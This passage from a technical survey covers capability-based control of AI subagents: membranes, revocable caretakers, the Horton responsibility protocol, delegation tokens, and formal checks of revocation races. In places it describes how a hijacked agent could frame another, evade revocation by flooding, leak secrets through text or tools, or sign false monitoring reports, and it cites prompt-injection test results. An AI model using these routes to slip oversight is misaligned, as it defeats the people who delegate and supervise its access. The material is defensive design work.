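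### One membrane around each subagent

An orchestrator can put every reference it gives the reviewer behind one membrane, M1. When the reviewer spawns the formatter, it makes a second membrane, M2, around what it passes on:

```
C2, gate2 = make_membrane(C1, {read})
```

The formatter's `read("annex")` goes through C2 and C1 to the contract. The annex comes back as A1, and M2 wraps that as A2. The formatter can perform only the operations that appear on both lists on any object it reaches through both membranes. A chain of caretakers gives the same guarantee for a single object, and nested membranes extend it to everything reachable from that object.

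Turning off `gate1` therefore cuts off the whole subtree. An M1 wrapper never returns an unwrapped reference, so any route to the contract from the formatter, or from an agent it spawns, passes through M1. The orchestrator doesn't need a list of the subagents or the references they picked up. The only condition is that everything the subtree can reach on the orchestrator's side came through M1.

The two agents don't have to coordinate their restrictions. Miller shows this with a program that receives a reference through which it can only send numbers in one direction. The program puts its own membrane around that reference before lending it to a component that may have bugs. Both restrictions hold even if whoever imposed the first doesn't know about the second.

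As with caretakers, the orchestrator can't revoke only the formatter's access. Revocation also doesn't stop the two agents from running, using objects they made themselves or sending each other messages.

Unwrapping can let a hijacked agent spawn a child more powerful than itself. ezyang notes that unwrapping skips the security checks, which is acceptable only because whoever receives the original is in the same domain as the original. Suppose the reviewer spawns a formatter by calling a service on the orchestrator's side through M1, and names C1 as one of the formatter's starting references. Because C1 is crossing back to the orchestrator's side, the membrane swaps it for the real contract. The service then builds a formatter that can overwrite the contract and that `gate1` can't stop. To prevent this, the platform has to place each child on its parent's side of the membrane, much as the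 `grant` instruction of 1966 let a superior pass on only what it held.

The same swap happens when the orchestrator relays a reference between siblings. If the reviewer sends C1 to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator forwards it to the release writer through another membrane, the release writer gets a fresh wrapper under that membrane's rules, and turning off `gate1` won't affect it. Forwarding is in effect a new grant, and the orchestrator's code should treat it as one. If the reviewer sends C1 straight to the release writer, turning off `gate1` still disables it.

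Membranes also can't take away what a subagent already has. Miller notes that someone can lend revocable access to a program they didn't create, but can't impose a rule that requires removing its earlier rights. Miller's solution is to create the program in a controlled environment, where its creator supplies everything it starts with. This works well for a newly spawned subagent, but not for a long-running one that the orchestrator only contacts.

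The switch is also less reliable over a network. If the wrappers run on the contract store's machine and the network fails, the `disable` message may never arrive, and the reviewer keeps its access. Miller points out that this is the reverse of the usual case, in which a lost message means that less happens. The remedy is a dead man's switch, which turns the gate off when it has not heard from its owner for a set time, so the reviewer can keep its access for no longer than that.

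### What still gets through

A membrane passes text through unchanged, and some text gives as much access as a reference. Suppose a clause contains the web address of the full price list and the password for it. The reviewer is allowed to read the clause through C1. If it can also fetch web pages, it can now open the price list, and neither the list of allowed operations nor `gate1` can prevent this. Similarly, an agent with a command line and the user's account can open a file once it has read the filename.

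Strings can carry authority past a membrane's wrappers if the surrounding system accepts them as proof of permission. Miller explains that on a single platform that everyone relies on, text and authority can stay separate, because knowing an object's name gives nobody access to it. He builds a channel on such a platform that carries integers one way and no references. Separate machines on an open network can only send each other bits, and their access rights depend on secret keys, which are also bits. If one machine tells another all its secrets, the other can impersonate it completely. Miller mentions one system, the Client Utility, that ties a capability's bits to the channel on which they arrive, so that copying them to someone else achieves nothing. A service could do the same for a subagent by accepting its token only over that subagent's own connection.

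Wrapped functions are another gap. The *Isolated Realm Code Execution Design Document*, which specifies a JavaScript membrane library, says that a wrapped function still runs on its home side with all the powers it has there. If the host blocks network access for untrusted code but gives it a function that uses the network internally, that function still works. In the contract case, the orchestrator might lend the reviewer a `convert` tool that uploads documents to an online converter. The contract would then leave the company even though the membrane wraps the tool and its result. The document says that the library provides integrity, not security, and leaves security policy to the rules that its users write.

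Membranes also have no effect on anything that doesn't cross them, such as what two subagents exchange through a shared disk or global variable. Van Cutsem adds that a membrane within one process gives no protection if the code behind it crashes or uses up all the memory.

Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005), in *Capability confinement by membranes*, used the same name for a different mechanism that deals with part of this. In their design, each piece of code runs in a context that has a list of the references it may use. A reference can reach the code by any route, but the code can't use it until somebody exports it to that context. This would block the use of a reference leaked through a shared variable. However, the design separates naming a thing from having permission to use it, which the paper acknowledges can bring back confused deputies. An attacker could also try to prevent revocation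 by confining the revoker. The paper recommends these membranes only as a backup to careful capability design.

### Which agent interfaces have references to wrap

Most agents never handle a reference, because the model reads and writes only text. A membrane can work only in the software around the model, often called the harness, and only if the harness keeps references distinct from text.

The harness could do this by keeping the references itself and showing the model only numbers. If the reviewer wrote "read 7", the harness would look up entry 7 in the reviewer's list and find C1. Mentioning "7" in a message to the release writer would not give the release writer access to C1, because entry 7 in the release writer's list would be empty or hold a different reference. To pass on the reference, the reviewer would have to use a separate operation, which the harness could send through a membrane.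 Each list works like Dennis and Van Horn's C-list, with a language model in place of the program.

Some software already passes live references. The documentation for *Capnp.Rpc.Membrane*, a module in Cap'n Proto for Haskell, describes membranes for calls between programs, which also cover any objects in the arguments and results. Agents that write and run code could receive live objects too, but this is safe only in a language that protects a wrapper's private state. Ordinary Python does not, because code can inspect the objects it holds and extract what a wrapper hides.

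| Interface | What reaches the subagent | Can a membrane wrap it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and messages between agents | Text | Only if the harness keeps the references and shows numbers |
| Command line under the user's account | Pathnames and the account's powers | No |
| Agent-written code in a restricted language | Live objects | Yes, if there are no shared global variables |
| Remote calls that carry references, as in Cap'n Proto | Live references to remote objects | Yes |

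No agent runtime from 2025 or 2026 seems to put membranes around its subagents or pass live object references between them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime with a similar purpose that checks names instead of wrapping references. Each agent process holds capabilities, which are records that specify a resource, the permitted operations, the holder and sometimes an expiry date or a limit on uses. The runtime checks these records when an operation accesses the resource, so an attacker who knows a file path or object identifier can't use it without a matching record. A child's capabilities can't be broader than its parent's. In Zhang's tests, unauthorized effects and wrongful refusals were both 0 out of 119.

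Agent libOS also tracks text, which a membrane lets through freely. The runtime labels data with its sensitivity and source, and checks the labels before sending the data to an outside destination. Messages between agents keep their labels, so the reviewer can't get a confidential clause past the check by having the formatter send it. The labels cover only data that passes through the runtime, and Zhang does not claim to stop an approved recipient from forwarding the text.

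## The Horton protocol: recording who is responsible for delegated authority

Neither a caretaker nor a membrane records who uses it. If the reviewer or the formatter reads the contract through K1 a thousand times overnight, the orchestrator can turn K1 off, but it can't tell which agent to stop trusting.

An old objection to capabilities is that they work for any bearer, as a banknote does, so when something goes wrong in a system built on them, there seems to be no way to tell who is responsible. Gligor and colleagues made this criticism in a 1987 report. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007) wrote that nobody had refuted it and that it had led some people to give up the benefits of capabilities. They responded with a protocol called Horton, short for Higher-Order Responsibility Tracking of Objects in Networks and named after the Dr. Seuss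 elephant.

The Horton paper illustrates the need for blame with a wiki that lets strangers edit pages but gives them only read access to the history. If someone posts abuse, an editor can restore the page and suspend that person. The editor needs a name to do this, and the suspension would do little good if the protected history hadn't made the damage repairable. Access lists supply names because the system tags each action with a user's account, but they leave programs with ambient authority. Capabilities avoid ambient authority but seemed to lack the names needed for blame.

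### How Alice introduces Bob to Carol

Alice, Bob and Carol don't trust one another, and they contribute objects A, B and C, respectively. A executes `b.foo(c)`, which sends B the message `foo` with a reference to C. In a plain capability system, B would now hold a direct reference to C, and Carol could not tell Bob's requests from Alice's.

Horton puts two objects on every such connection. A proxy on the sender's side logs each outgoing message and encodes it. A stub on the receiver's side logs the message, decodes it and delivers it. The proxy and stub each carry the name of the party at the other end. At the start, Alice's proxy P1 leads to Bob's stub S1 and on to B, while her proxy P2 leads to Carol's stub S2 and on to C. Both stubs carry Alice's name. A, B and C need no changes.

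A "name" in Horton is an object. Alice's public `Who` has an operation `seal`, which puts something in a box that only the matching `unseal` on her private `BeAlice` can open. The protocol treats whoever holds `BeAlice` as Alice. The pair works like a public and a private encryption key but needs no cryptography on a single machine. In tvcutsem's *Horton in JavaScript* (2023), a box is an empty object, and `Who` and `BeAlice` share a hidden table of what each box contains.

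When A sends its message, five things happen:

1. P1 receives `foo` with P2 as the argument, and looks up what P2 stands for: the stub S2 and Carol's `Who`.
2. P1 sends S2 the request `intro(Bob's Who)`. With this, Alice asks Carol to set up access for Bob.
3. S2 creates a new stub for C, S3, under Bob's name. It wraps S3 as a gift that only Bob can open and returns the gift to P1.
4. P1 sends `foo` to S1, along with the gift and Carol's `Who`.
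5. S1 opens the gift, puts a new proxy P3 in front of S3 under Carol's name, and gives P3 to B.

B can now use C through P3 and S3. Carol's log attributes those requests to Bob, and Bob's log attributes C's behavior to Carol. Simplified, Carol's and Bob's stubs both run this code:

```
make_stub(be_me, who_blame, target):
    return a new object with two operations:
        intro(who_new):
            log that who_blame is introducing who_new
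            s = make_stub(be_me, who_new, target)
            return wrap(s, who_new, be_me)
        deliver(operation, gift, who_provider):
            log that who_blame is asking for operation
            s = unwrap(gift, who_provider, be_me)
            return target.operation(make_proxy(who_provider, s))
```

Alice can bypass `intro` and give Bob S2 itself, but Carol would then blame her for whatever Bob did with it. Anyone who shares access this way stays responsible for how it is used.

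### Two ways for Alice to cheat

The gift wrapping looks fussy, and Miller and colleagues justify it on the project's web page with a series of simpler versions that fail.

If Carol returned S3 unwrapped, Alice could keep a copy as it passed through her P1 on its way to Bob. Carol would then log any messages Alice sent through it under Bob's name. In the contract case, a hijacked reviewer could share the contract with a stranger and cause the orchestrator to suspend the formatter for it.

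Carol could prevent that by sealing S3 with Bob's `Who`, so that only Bob can get it out. But Bob's `Who` is public, so Alice could build a false S3, seal it for Bob in the same way and attach Carol's `Who`. Bob would unseal it, mistake it for Carol's service and blame Carol when it returned a doctored contract.

Horton's version makes each side prove who it is:

```
wrap(stub, who_receiver, be_me):
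    provide = a function of fill_box:
        fill = be_me.unseal(fill_box)
        fill(stub)
    return who_receiver.seal(provide)

unwrap(gift, who_provider, be_me):
    provide = be_me.unseal(gift)
    result  = nothing
    fill    = a function of stub:  result = stub
    provide(who_provider.seal(fill))
    return result
```

Carol seals a function, `provide`, instead of the stub. Only Bob can unseal it. He then makes a function `fill` that stores whatever it receives, seals it in a box that only Carol can open, and calls `provide` with the box. Carol's code opens the box and uses `fill` to deliver S3. If Alice forged the gift, her false `provide` gets a box she can't open, and Bob receives nothing.

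### What Horton assumes

Every step above assumes connections that already have the right names attached. Horton makes a new connection from two existing ones, and in a May 2007 draft Miller and colleagues say that it contributes nothing to first contact. The JavaScript port doesn't handle first contact either, so its test code creates all three parties and gives each one's `Who` to the others.

Carol also has to take part in every delegation, because her stub makes S3. Miller and colleagues point to two systems outside the object-capability tradition, Petmail and SPKI, in which Alice can delegate without contacting Carol. They leave doing the same with object references to future work.

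The logs prove nothing to outsiders, because each party keeps its own and could write anything in it. Miller and colleagues chose this deliberately and accept that Bob can fool himself by logging bad data. Code written in good faith can also log things that never happened. In the sample output of Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking (Horton)*, a Scala version, Carol's log contains a line in which Bob asks her to "meet Carol". The demonstration passes a proxy as a dummy argument, which triggers a needless introduction that an auditor would take for a delegation.

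Like a membrane, Horton cannot control text. The JavaScript version passes plain values through unwrapped because they "carry no authority", but an access token does carry authority. If the reviewer reads a clause and pastes it into a message to the formatter, the orchestrator's log will list only the reviewer.

### Cutting off the formatter, or the reviewer

In the contract case, Carol is the orchestrator, Alice is the reviewer and Bob is the formatter. The reviewer sends the formatter a request with the contract as its argument, and the orchestrator's software makes a separate stub for the formatter.

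That new stub points directly at the contract. In the published code, S2 creates S3 with the same target that S2 has, and S3 keeps no reference to S2. The JavaScript and Scala versions do the same. None of the three includes an off switch, though the 2007 paper marks the places where each party can insert its own checks, and describes Carol revoking Bob's access by shutting off her "Bob" stubs. Suppose the orchestrator adds a switch to every stub. The result differs from a chain of caretakers in almost every respect:

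| Action | Chain of caretakers | Horton with switches |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator stops only the formatter | Needs the reviewer's help | Turns off S3 |
| The orchestrator turns off the reviewer's access | The formatter's access ends too | The formatter's access continues |
| The reviewer stops the formatter | Turns off K2 | Has to ask the orchestrator |
| The reviewer narrows the formatter's access | Adds a filter to K2 | Can't do it through `intro`, which takes only a name |

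Losing the automatic cutoff is serious for subagents because a hijacked reviewer whose own stub no longer works can still have the formatter read the clauses and send back the text.

The orchestrator can repair this because it took part in the introduction and logged that the reviewer introduced the formatter, so it can find S3 and turn that off too. Alternatively, `intro` could give each new stub a reference to its parent's switch, and the stub would work only while both its own switch and its parent's were on. Turning off the reviewer would then stop the formatter, but not the other way around. This would take only a line or two of code, but none of the published versions has it.

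Alice can also choose to keep the responsibility, which Miller and colleagues call a feature. She can do this by putting her own stub in front of P2 and giving Bob access to the stub. This recreates a chain of caretakers, and only Alice appears in Carol's log. If a reviewer wants the formatter to see only one clause, this is also the only way to add that restriction without the orchestrator's help. One tree can contain both arrangements.

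### When Bob may be Alice under another name

Bob's name appears in Carol's log, but all she knows about him is that Alice introduced him, and Alice could have invented him. Miller and colleagues therefore add the condition that Carol should blame Bob separately only once she knows that he is independent of Alice. Until then, she should blame Alice for the actions of both, and in that case a false entry under Bob's name would do no harm, according to the May 2007 draft.

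A spawned subagent usually fails this test. The reviewer decided that the formatter should exist, wrote its prompt and chose what it would read. If the reviewer's code also generated the formatter's identity, it may have kept a copy of `BeBob`. The reviewer could then open the gift meant for the formatter and use S3 itself, which brings back the framing attack that the wrapping was meant to prevent. If the orchestrator suspends the formatter, the reviewer can spawn another under a new name.

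The platform can partly fix this by having the harness create each new agent's identity and give the private half only to that agent's process. The log then shows which process sent each request, but it still can't show which agent originated the request. If a reviewer gives a formatter a malicious prompt and the formatter follows it, the log shows the formatter as the sender, even though it was only carrying out the reviewer's instructions.

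"Blame" is a practical matter here, because the orchestrator has to decide whose access to suspend. The pseudonym condition suggests these defaults:

| Situation | Whose access to suspend |
|---|---|
| The reviewer generated the formatter's identity | The reviewer and everything it spawned |
| The platform generated it, but the reviewer wrote the instruction that did the damage | The reviewer and everything it spawned |
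| The formatter followed a hostile clause in the contract | The formatter, and the reviewer too if it read the same clause |
| The formatter is another company's service, which the orchestrator knew before | The formatter |
| The reviewer gave that service access its task didn't need | The formatter, plus the reviewer's right to delegate |

When the orchestrator can't tell which case it is facing, it should blame the parent. Suspending an innocent reviewer means repeating a task, but suspending only the formatter achieves almost nothing if an attacker controls the reviewer. The argument is weaker for a long-running reviewer with a lot of unfinished work, because a false alarm does more harm.

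In the mailing-list thread *A thought on principals* (Shapiro, 2025), Miller listed three kinds of misbehavior that Horton covers. The caller may misbehave, which Miller thinks is the only kind most people consider. The callee may also misbehave, as when a contract store returns altered text. Finally, either of them may hold the introducer responsible for what the other did. For example, a formatter that gets a corrupted contract from the store can reasonably complain to the reviewer that sent it there.

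### Signed delegation records

Karp, who co-wrote the Horton paper, argued in the same thread that assigning responsibility is "more direct" when the capabilities are certificates instead of object references. A certificate here is a signed statement that the holder of a certain key may use a certain resource.

In Karp's scheme, the orchestrator would create a root certificate for the contract. To delegate to the reviewer, it would issue a new certificate to a public key made for that purpose, add a label it uses to recognize the reviewer, and attach the root certificate to prove its right to delegate. The reviewer would do the same for the formatter. When the formatter asked for the contract, a verifier that the orchestrator controls would check every link back to the root.

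Each label only needs to mean something to whoever wrote it. If the formatter misuses the contract, the orchestrator finds the label it gave the reviewer and holds the reviewer responsible, and it's then up to the reviewer to deal with the formatter. Complaints about the contract go up the chain in the same way. This works well for spawned subagents because the orchestrator never has to decide whether the formatter is a real party or a pseudonym. It works less well for an independent service, because the orchestrator might want to bar that service no matter who brings it in, and it can't identify the service from a private label.

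Miller challenged Karp to find a case where certificates give a different result from Horton that isn't clearly worse. After Karp described the scheme, Miller thought it was close to Horton's logic and perhaps identical. Karp said it wouldn't be surprising if the two were equivalent, but nobody in the thread proved it. They did discuss one difference, which is that a signed certificate can show a third party that a delegation took place, while Horton's logs are only as trustworthy as whoever kept them, unless the underlying system provides signatures.

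Signatures don't prove who acted, either. Shapiro started the thread by suggesting that a system could label the set of capabilities each user receives at login and use the label for audits. Karp replied that people share their login credentials, so "you can't know who did it; you can only know who to hold responsible". Ben Laurie remarked that auditors don't want to hear this. Another participant didn't want to be blamed for something done with stolen credentials. An agent could likewise be blamed for what others do with its token if the token leaks into a shared scratchpad.

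### Tying an agent to a person

For a company or a court, it is not much help to learn that the reviewer was responsible, because a reviewer can't pay damages. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to trace an agent's actions to a human. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "sign in with Google", and use three signed tokens:

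- A user ID token, which the sign-in provider already issues today, identifies the person.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, its limits and its relationships to other AI systems.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, until when, and where to check for revocation.

In the contract case, the user would sign a token that lets the orchestrator read one contract until the end of the day. The contract store would check the dates and the signature, which would identify the person responsible for the request.

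The proposal covers the first contact that Horton leaves out. Two agents from different organizations exchange credentials, and each checks the other's through the sign-in provider that issued them. The providers vouch for one another. This establishes that the formatter belongs to another company, which is the evidence of independence that Carol needed. The check is less useful for agents spawned by one user's orchestrator, since they all trace back to that user. The agent ID's relationships field could name the parent, if the issuer knows it.

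The proposal is vaguer about delegation further down the chain. The user signs the delegation token for the first agent. For cases where that agent passes work to another, South and colleagues describe an exchange in which the receiving agent reads the plain-language limits and replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the system logs the result. A hijacked reviewer could therefore approve its own formatter's reading of the rules. South and colleagues warn that language models may mistranslate such limits and that prompt injection could widen them. They recommend enforcing access to resources with structured rules and treating plain-language limits on tasks as guidance.

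They also list drawbacks. Users may have to sign in again for every service, and sign-in providers can see which services each agent visits. An attacker may attach a genuine agent ID to their own agent, much as Alice could pose as Bob with a stolen stub.

The law may hold the user or the company responsible even without such tokens. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer, but lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own service. Under the agency-law doctrine of "apparent authority", someone may also be bound by what a representative reasonably seemed entitled to do. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how these doctrines will apply to autonomous agents, and argue that verifiable delegation would make responsibility depend less on what authority an agent appeared to have.

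### Responsibility that stays with the delegator

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a design for markets in which agents hire one another. Under its rules, an agent that accepts a task is responsible for all of it, even if a subcontractor is at fault. If the formatter causes a loss, the orchestrator holds the reviewer liable under their agreement, and the reviewer seeks compensation from the formatter under theirs. Responsibility is traced hop by hop, as in Karp's rule, but through contracts instead of certificates.

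Monitoring follows the same route. The reviewer, not the orchestrator, watches the formatter and sends up a signed report, for example that the subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87. The orchestrator checks how well the reviewer monitors, perhaps by requiring a third party to certify its methods. This scales better than having every agent watch every other, but it relies on the agent that an attacker would most like to control. A hijacked reviewer can sign a favorable report about a formatter that has mailed out the contract. Under Horton, the orchestrator itself logs each of the formatter's requests for the contract, which gives it a better record of access to a sensitive object than the reviewer's report does.

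Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain of delegation, responsibility becomes so diffuse that nobody seems to have any. They propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, and warn against including a person merely to take the blame for decisions they could not control.

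A firebreak, where an agent must either accept liability or stop to ask, makes sense between companies. Inside one company's tree of subagents, the reviewer has no money or reputation to lose, so only the company running it can accept liability. Stopping to ask is still useful there, especially before something irreversible such as sending an email. The proposed remedies for invented identities have the same limit. A bidder in a market can put down a deposit, which makes a thousand fake agents expensive, but a reviewer that spawns formatters would be risking its owner's deposit.

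*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and treats subagents as a separate layer, between the orchestrator and its tools, where authority can drift. It finds few documented deployments that reliably ensure, from end to end, that every consequential action can be traced to a human, stays within what that human delegated and can be challenged afterwards.

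## What model checking and machine-checked proofs found in these patterns

The case for caretakers, membranes and Horton has so far rested on people reading short programs and reasoning about them. That works poorly for concurrent programs, whose steps can interleave in more orders than a reader is likely to consider. Several researchers have instead checked the patterns by machine, which revealed a flaw in the standard caretaker.

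A model checker takes a simplified system with a fixed number of objects, works out every state the system can reach, and tests a rule in each one. If the rule fails, the tool prints the steps that led to the failure. If it never fails, the rule holds for that model, though perhaps not for a larger one. A proof assistant checks every step of a general proof written out in full. Such a proof can cover programs of any size and attackers that nobody thought to list, but writing it takes much more work than model checking.

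### Three patterns in two settings

Murray checked a membrane, a membrane with an off switch, and a sealer of the kind Horton uses for its gifts with FDR, a model checker for systems that exchange messages. The untrusted objects in the model may send any reference they hold to any object they can reach. Murray tested each pattern both in a single-threaded programming language, where only one object runs at a time, and in an operating system, where all objects run at once. A tree of subagents is more like the operating system, since the orchestrator, reviewer and formatter can all work at once.

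Stefan and Mitchell (2011), in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, repeated Murray's analysis with a different model checker, Murphi. They found the same failures and, unlike Murray, designed repairs.

| Pattern | Property it should have | One object runs at a time | Objects run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Every message that passes through it arrives wrapped | Holds | Holds |
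| Revocable forwarder (caretaker) | It forwards nothing after revocation | Holds | Fails |
| Sealer | Only someone with the right box can get the contents | Holds | Fails |

The results depend on which behaviors are included in the models. FDR at first reported that the sealer failed in the single-threaded language too, but the attack required an object to return its answer to the wrong caller. Languages such as Joe-E and Caja make that impossible, and the sealer passed once Murray ruled it out. A model can also miss real attacks. Murray's model could not easily represent an object being called again before it has finished its first call, and a real sealer had a flaw of this kind.

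Neither model lets objects create new ones, so neither directly covers a reviewer that keeps spawning formatters. Murray handles this by modelling an object and all its children as a single object with their combined behaviour. Stefan and Mitchell's model also allows at most four messages in transit at once.

### The race in the revocable forwarder

Stefan and Mitchell state the caretaker's property with a clock that ticks whenever an object sends a message. For a forwarder F and its on/off flag E, there must never be a message m such that

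sender(m) = F, E is off, and t(E) < t(m),

where t(E) is the time when the flag last changed and t(m) is the time when F sent the message.

Murphi found a six-step violation. In the contract case, suppose the formatter's `read` has already passed K2, the reviewer's caretaker, when the orchestrator decides to turn off K1:

1. The `read` arrives at K1.
2. K1 asks its flag whether forwarding is on.
3. The flag answers "true".
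4. The orchestrator calls `gate1.disable()`, and the flag changes to "false".
5. The gate confirms to the orchestrator that access is off.
6. K1 acts on the answer from step 3 and forwards the `read` to the contract.

This can't happen in a sequential program, because K1 checks the flag and forwards the message before any other code runs. When the parts run concurrently, the orchestrator can act after K1 checks the flag but before it forwards the message. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) extends the idea to systems that govern AI agents and argues that this gap remains when a monitor runs alongside an action instead of in the same step.

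A late `read` often does little harm, since the formatter could have read the same clause a moment earlier. It matters more if the orchestrator relies on the confirmation. For example, the orchestrator may turn off K1 so that it can add confidential figures to the contract, and the late `read` would then return those figures. A late `write` or email could do damage directly. The model also doesn't limit how long K1 may wait between steps 3 and 6.

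The repair is to put the flag and the forwarding into one object that handles one message at a time:

```
make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    gate = a new object that handles one message at a time:
        disable():  enabled = false
        forward(operation, arguments):
            if enabled:  return target.operation(arguments)
            otherwise:   fail with "disabled"
    caretaker = a new object that passes every message to gate.forward
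    return caretaker, gate
```

The caretaker no longer makes any decision, so it can't act on an outdated answer. The gate handles `disable` either before or after a given `forward`, never during it. Murphi explored 13.72 million states of the repaired pattern and found no violation. Stefan and Mitchell also reproduced the original race in a distributed subset of the language E, with the target, gate and forwarder in three separate processes, so the flaw also occurs outside the model.

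The property forbids sending a message after the switch changes, but it allows a message sent earlier to arrive afterward. This may happen with a `read` if the gate takes its next message without waiting for the contract's answer. Outside services have queues too, and Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that an operation already prepared can still go through after its token is revoked.

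Murphi also found a problem that Murray's analysis had missed. The `disable` call is itself a message, and a hijacked formatter could delay it by flooding the network with requests. The repaired version has the same weakness. Stefan and Mitchell solve this by merging the gate with the object that controls it, so that disabling the gate needs no message. For subagents, this means keeping the flag in the orchestrator's own harness, with the drawback that all the traffic must pass through it.

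### A sealer that opens the wrong box

The sealer fails for a similar reason. In the version that both papers tested, a box and its unsealer share a slot. The unsealer clears the slot, calls the box it receives, and reads whatever the box put there. An attacker can give the unsealer a fake box and wait for somebody else to open the real one before the unsealer reads the slot. The unsealer then gives the attacker the real contents. The attack worked in negligible time with two processes in E.

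In the repaired version, a box puts both its contents and a reference to itself in the slot, and the unsealer checks that the reference is to the box it received. Horton's JavaScript port avoids the shared slot by looking up each box in a table.

Stefan and Mitchell attacked a real file system, Tahoe-LAFS, whose capabilities are strings of text, like an agent's access tokens. Tahoe-LAFS was supposed to ensure that a user with read-only access to a directory got only read-only access to everything inside it, much as a read-only membrane does. But someone with full access can save the directory's read-write string in a file there, and a read-only user who opens the file can then write to the directory. Stefan and Mitchell confirmed this on the project's public test network. The membrane had passed every check, but those checks used a model in which text can't act as a capability.

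### Robust safety

In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) proved that the caretaker, membrane and sealing patterns are safe alongside any untrusted code, not just in small models. They used Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory, and checked the proofs in the Coq proof assistant. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists the first formal safety proof for the core of the Rust language as Iris's best-known application.

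The guarantee concerns assertions, which are statements in the trusted code that should always be true, such as "this cell contains an even number". Trusted code is robustly safe if its assertions never fail, whatever program surrounds it. The theorem has three conditions:

- The trusted code is complete, with no undefined variables.
- Somebody has proved that it hands out only "low" values.
- The surrounding program contains no assertions of its own and no ready-made memory addresses.

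A low value is one from which no code can extract a direct reference to private state. Numbers are always low. A pair is low if both its parts are, and a function is low if it returns only low results whenever it receives a low argument.

Swasey and colleagues' read-only wrapper is safe to share only if reading its target always produces a low value. A `read` that returns the raw annex breaks that condition, so the proof fails for `make_reader(contract)`. The same condition applies to the caretaker. The membrane meets it by converting private references to low ones on the way out and converting them back on the way in.

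Their caretaker also uses a lock to rule out the race. A call takes the lock, checks the flag, runs the forwarded operation and releases the lock when the operation finishes. `disable` needs the same lock, so it waits for any call in progress. Once `disable` returns, the trusted code has exclusive access to the resource until it turns the caretaker on again. The orchestrator could safely add its confidential figures during that time.

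The drawback is that wrapped calls run one at a time, so a slow one delays revocation. If the reviewer's `convert` tool takes ten minutes, an orchestrator that has just discovered an attack would have to wait that long for confirmation. It would do better to block new calls at once and wait for the old one separately. The proof also doesn't guarantee that `disable` ever finishes. In the published code, a call to a disabled caretaker gets stuck while holding the lock, and then nobody can turn the caretaker back on. This doesn't contradict the proof, because no assertion fails. Practical code would release the lock and return an error.

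Robust safety protects the integrity of private state but not its secrecy. The theorem treats plain data as safe to share, so a caretaker can be robustly safe even if it reveals every clause of the contract to an attacker. The theorem also applies only to untrusted programs written in the proof's small language, which has no command line, shared disk or network. Swasey and colleagues were still working on extending the method to Firefox's more complicated membrane.

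Later work applies similar reasoning closer to the hardware. *Cerisier* (2026) builds on Cerise, a set of machine-checked proofs about a processor with built-in capabilities. The Cerise proofs show that arbitrary machine code can't exceed the authority of the capabilities it can reach.

### Capabilities in the types of an agent's code

All of these checks concern the code around an untrusted program, whereas *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the program that the agent writes. In the paper's system, TACIT, an agent submits short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly. The compiler rejects a program before it runs if the program could use a capability it shouldn't have.

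The compiler can do this because the type of a value lists the capabilities it may use. A function of type `String ->{mail} String` takes and returns text and may use the mailbox, while one of type `String -> String` may use no capabilities, so it can't send the text anywhere. Secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, which accepts only functions of the second type and keeps the result wrapped. To summarize a secret contract, the agent passes the wrapper to a separate, trusted language model. The user sees the summary, but the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. The wrapper therefore protects text that a membrane lets through.

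The types also limit how long access lasts. A program requests access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that would carry the access out of that block. Redell had proposed revoking references automatically when a called program returns, which is unnecessary here because no reference outlasts its block.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. Each model went through 131 trials, which combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 direct or deceptive requests for the secrets. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and MiniMax completed 90.0%, both higher than without it.

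TACIT's effect on usefulness varied. On simulated customer service, three models did slightly better writing typed programs than calling tools. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, o4-mini-high completed 53% of office tasks with TACIT and 81% with CaMeL, a rival design that tracks untrusted data while the program runs. AgentDojo scored one attack on TACIT as successful, but only because the agent quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. The agent had booked the right hotel.

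An agent could use the same types to give a subagent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler would reject any subagent code that went beyond them. That would narrow authority at every step of a chain without needing a forwarder, but Odersky and colleagues left testing it to future work. Their guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing or what an outside command does once an agent starts it. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but not yet for the restricted version of Scala that TACIT relies on.

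### What the proofs leave open

A proof applies to the program as described, which may differ from the one a company runs. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean to verify a design for agents' memory, states that the check certifies the formal statements, not their match with a deployed harness. The repaired caretaker, for instance, relies on checking and forwarding in a single step, which a harness spread over several servers may not do. Testing can narrow the gap. *AgentRFC* (2026) takes each failure that a model checker finds in an agent protocol and replays it against a live implementation.

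Some actions may also bypass the checked code. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists direct calls to a service, browser automation and shell commands among the routes a deployment must cover. When its prototype left one such route open, an action took effect immediately, even though every cryptographic check on the normal route still worked.

A proof also cannot show that the original grant was wise. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. If the orchestrator lets the formatter both read the contract and post public comments, a correct caretaker has to forward a comment that contains the contract.

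## Can authority grow along a chain of delegated grants?

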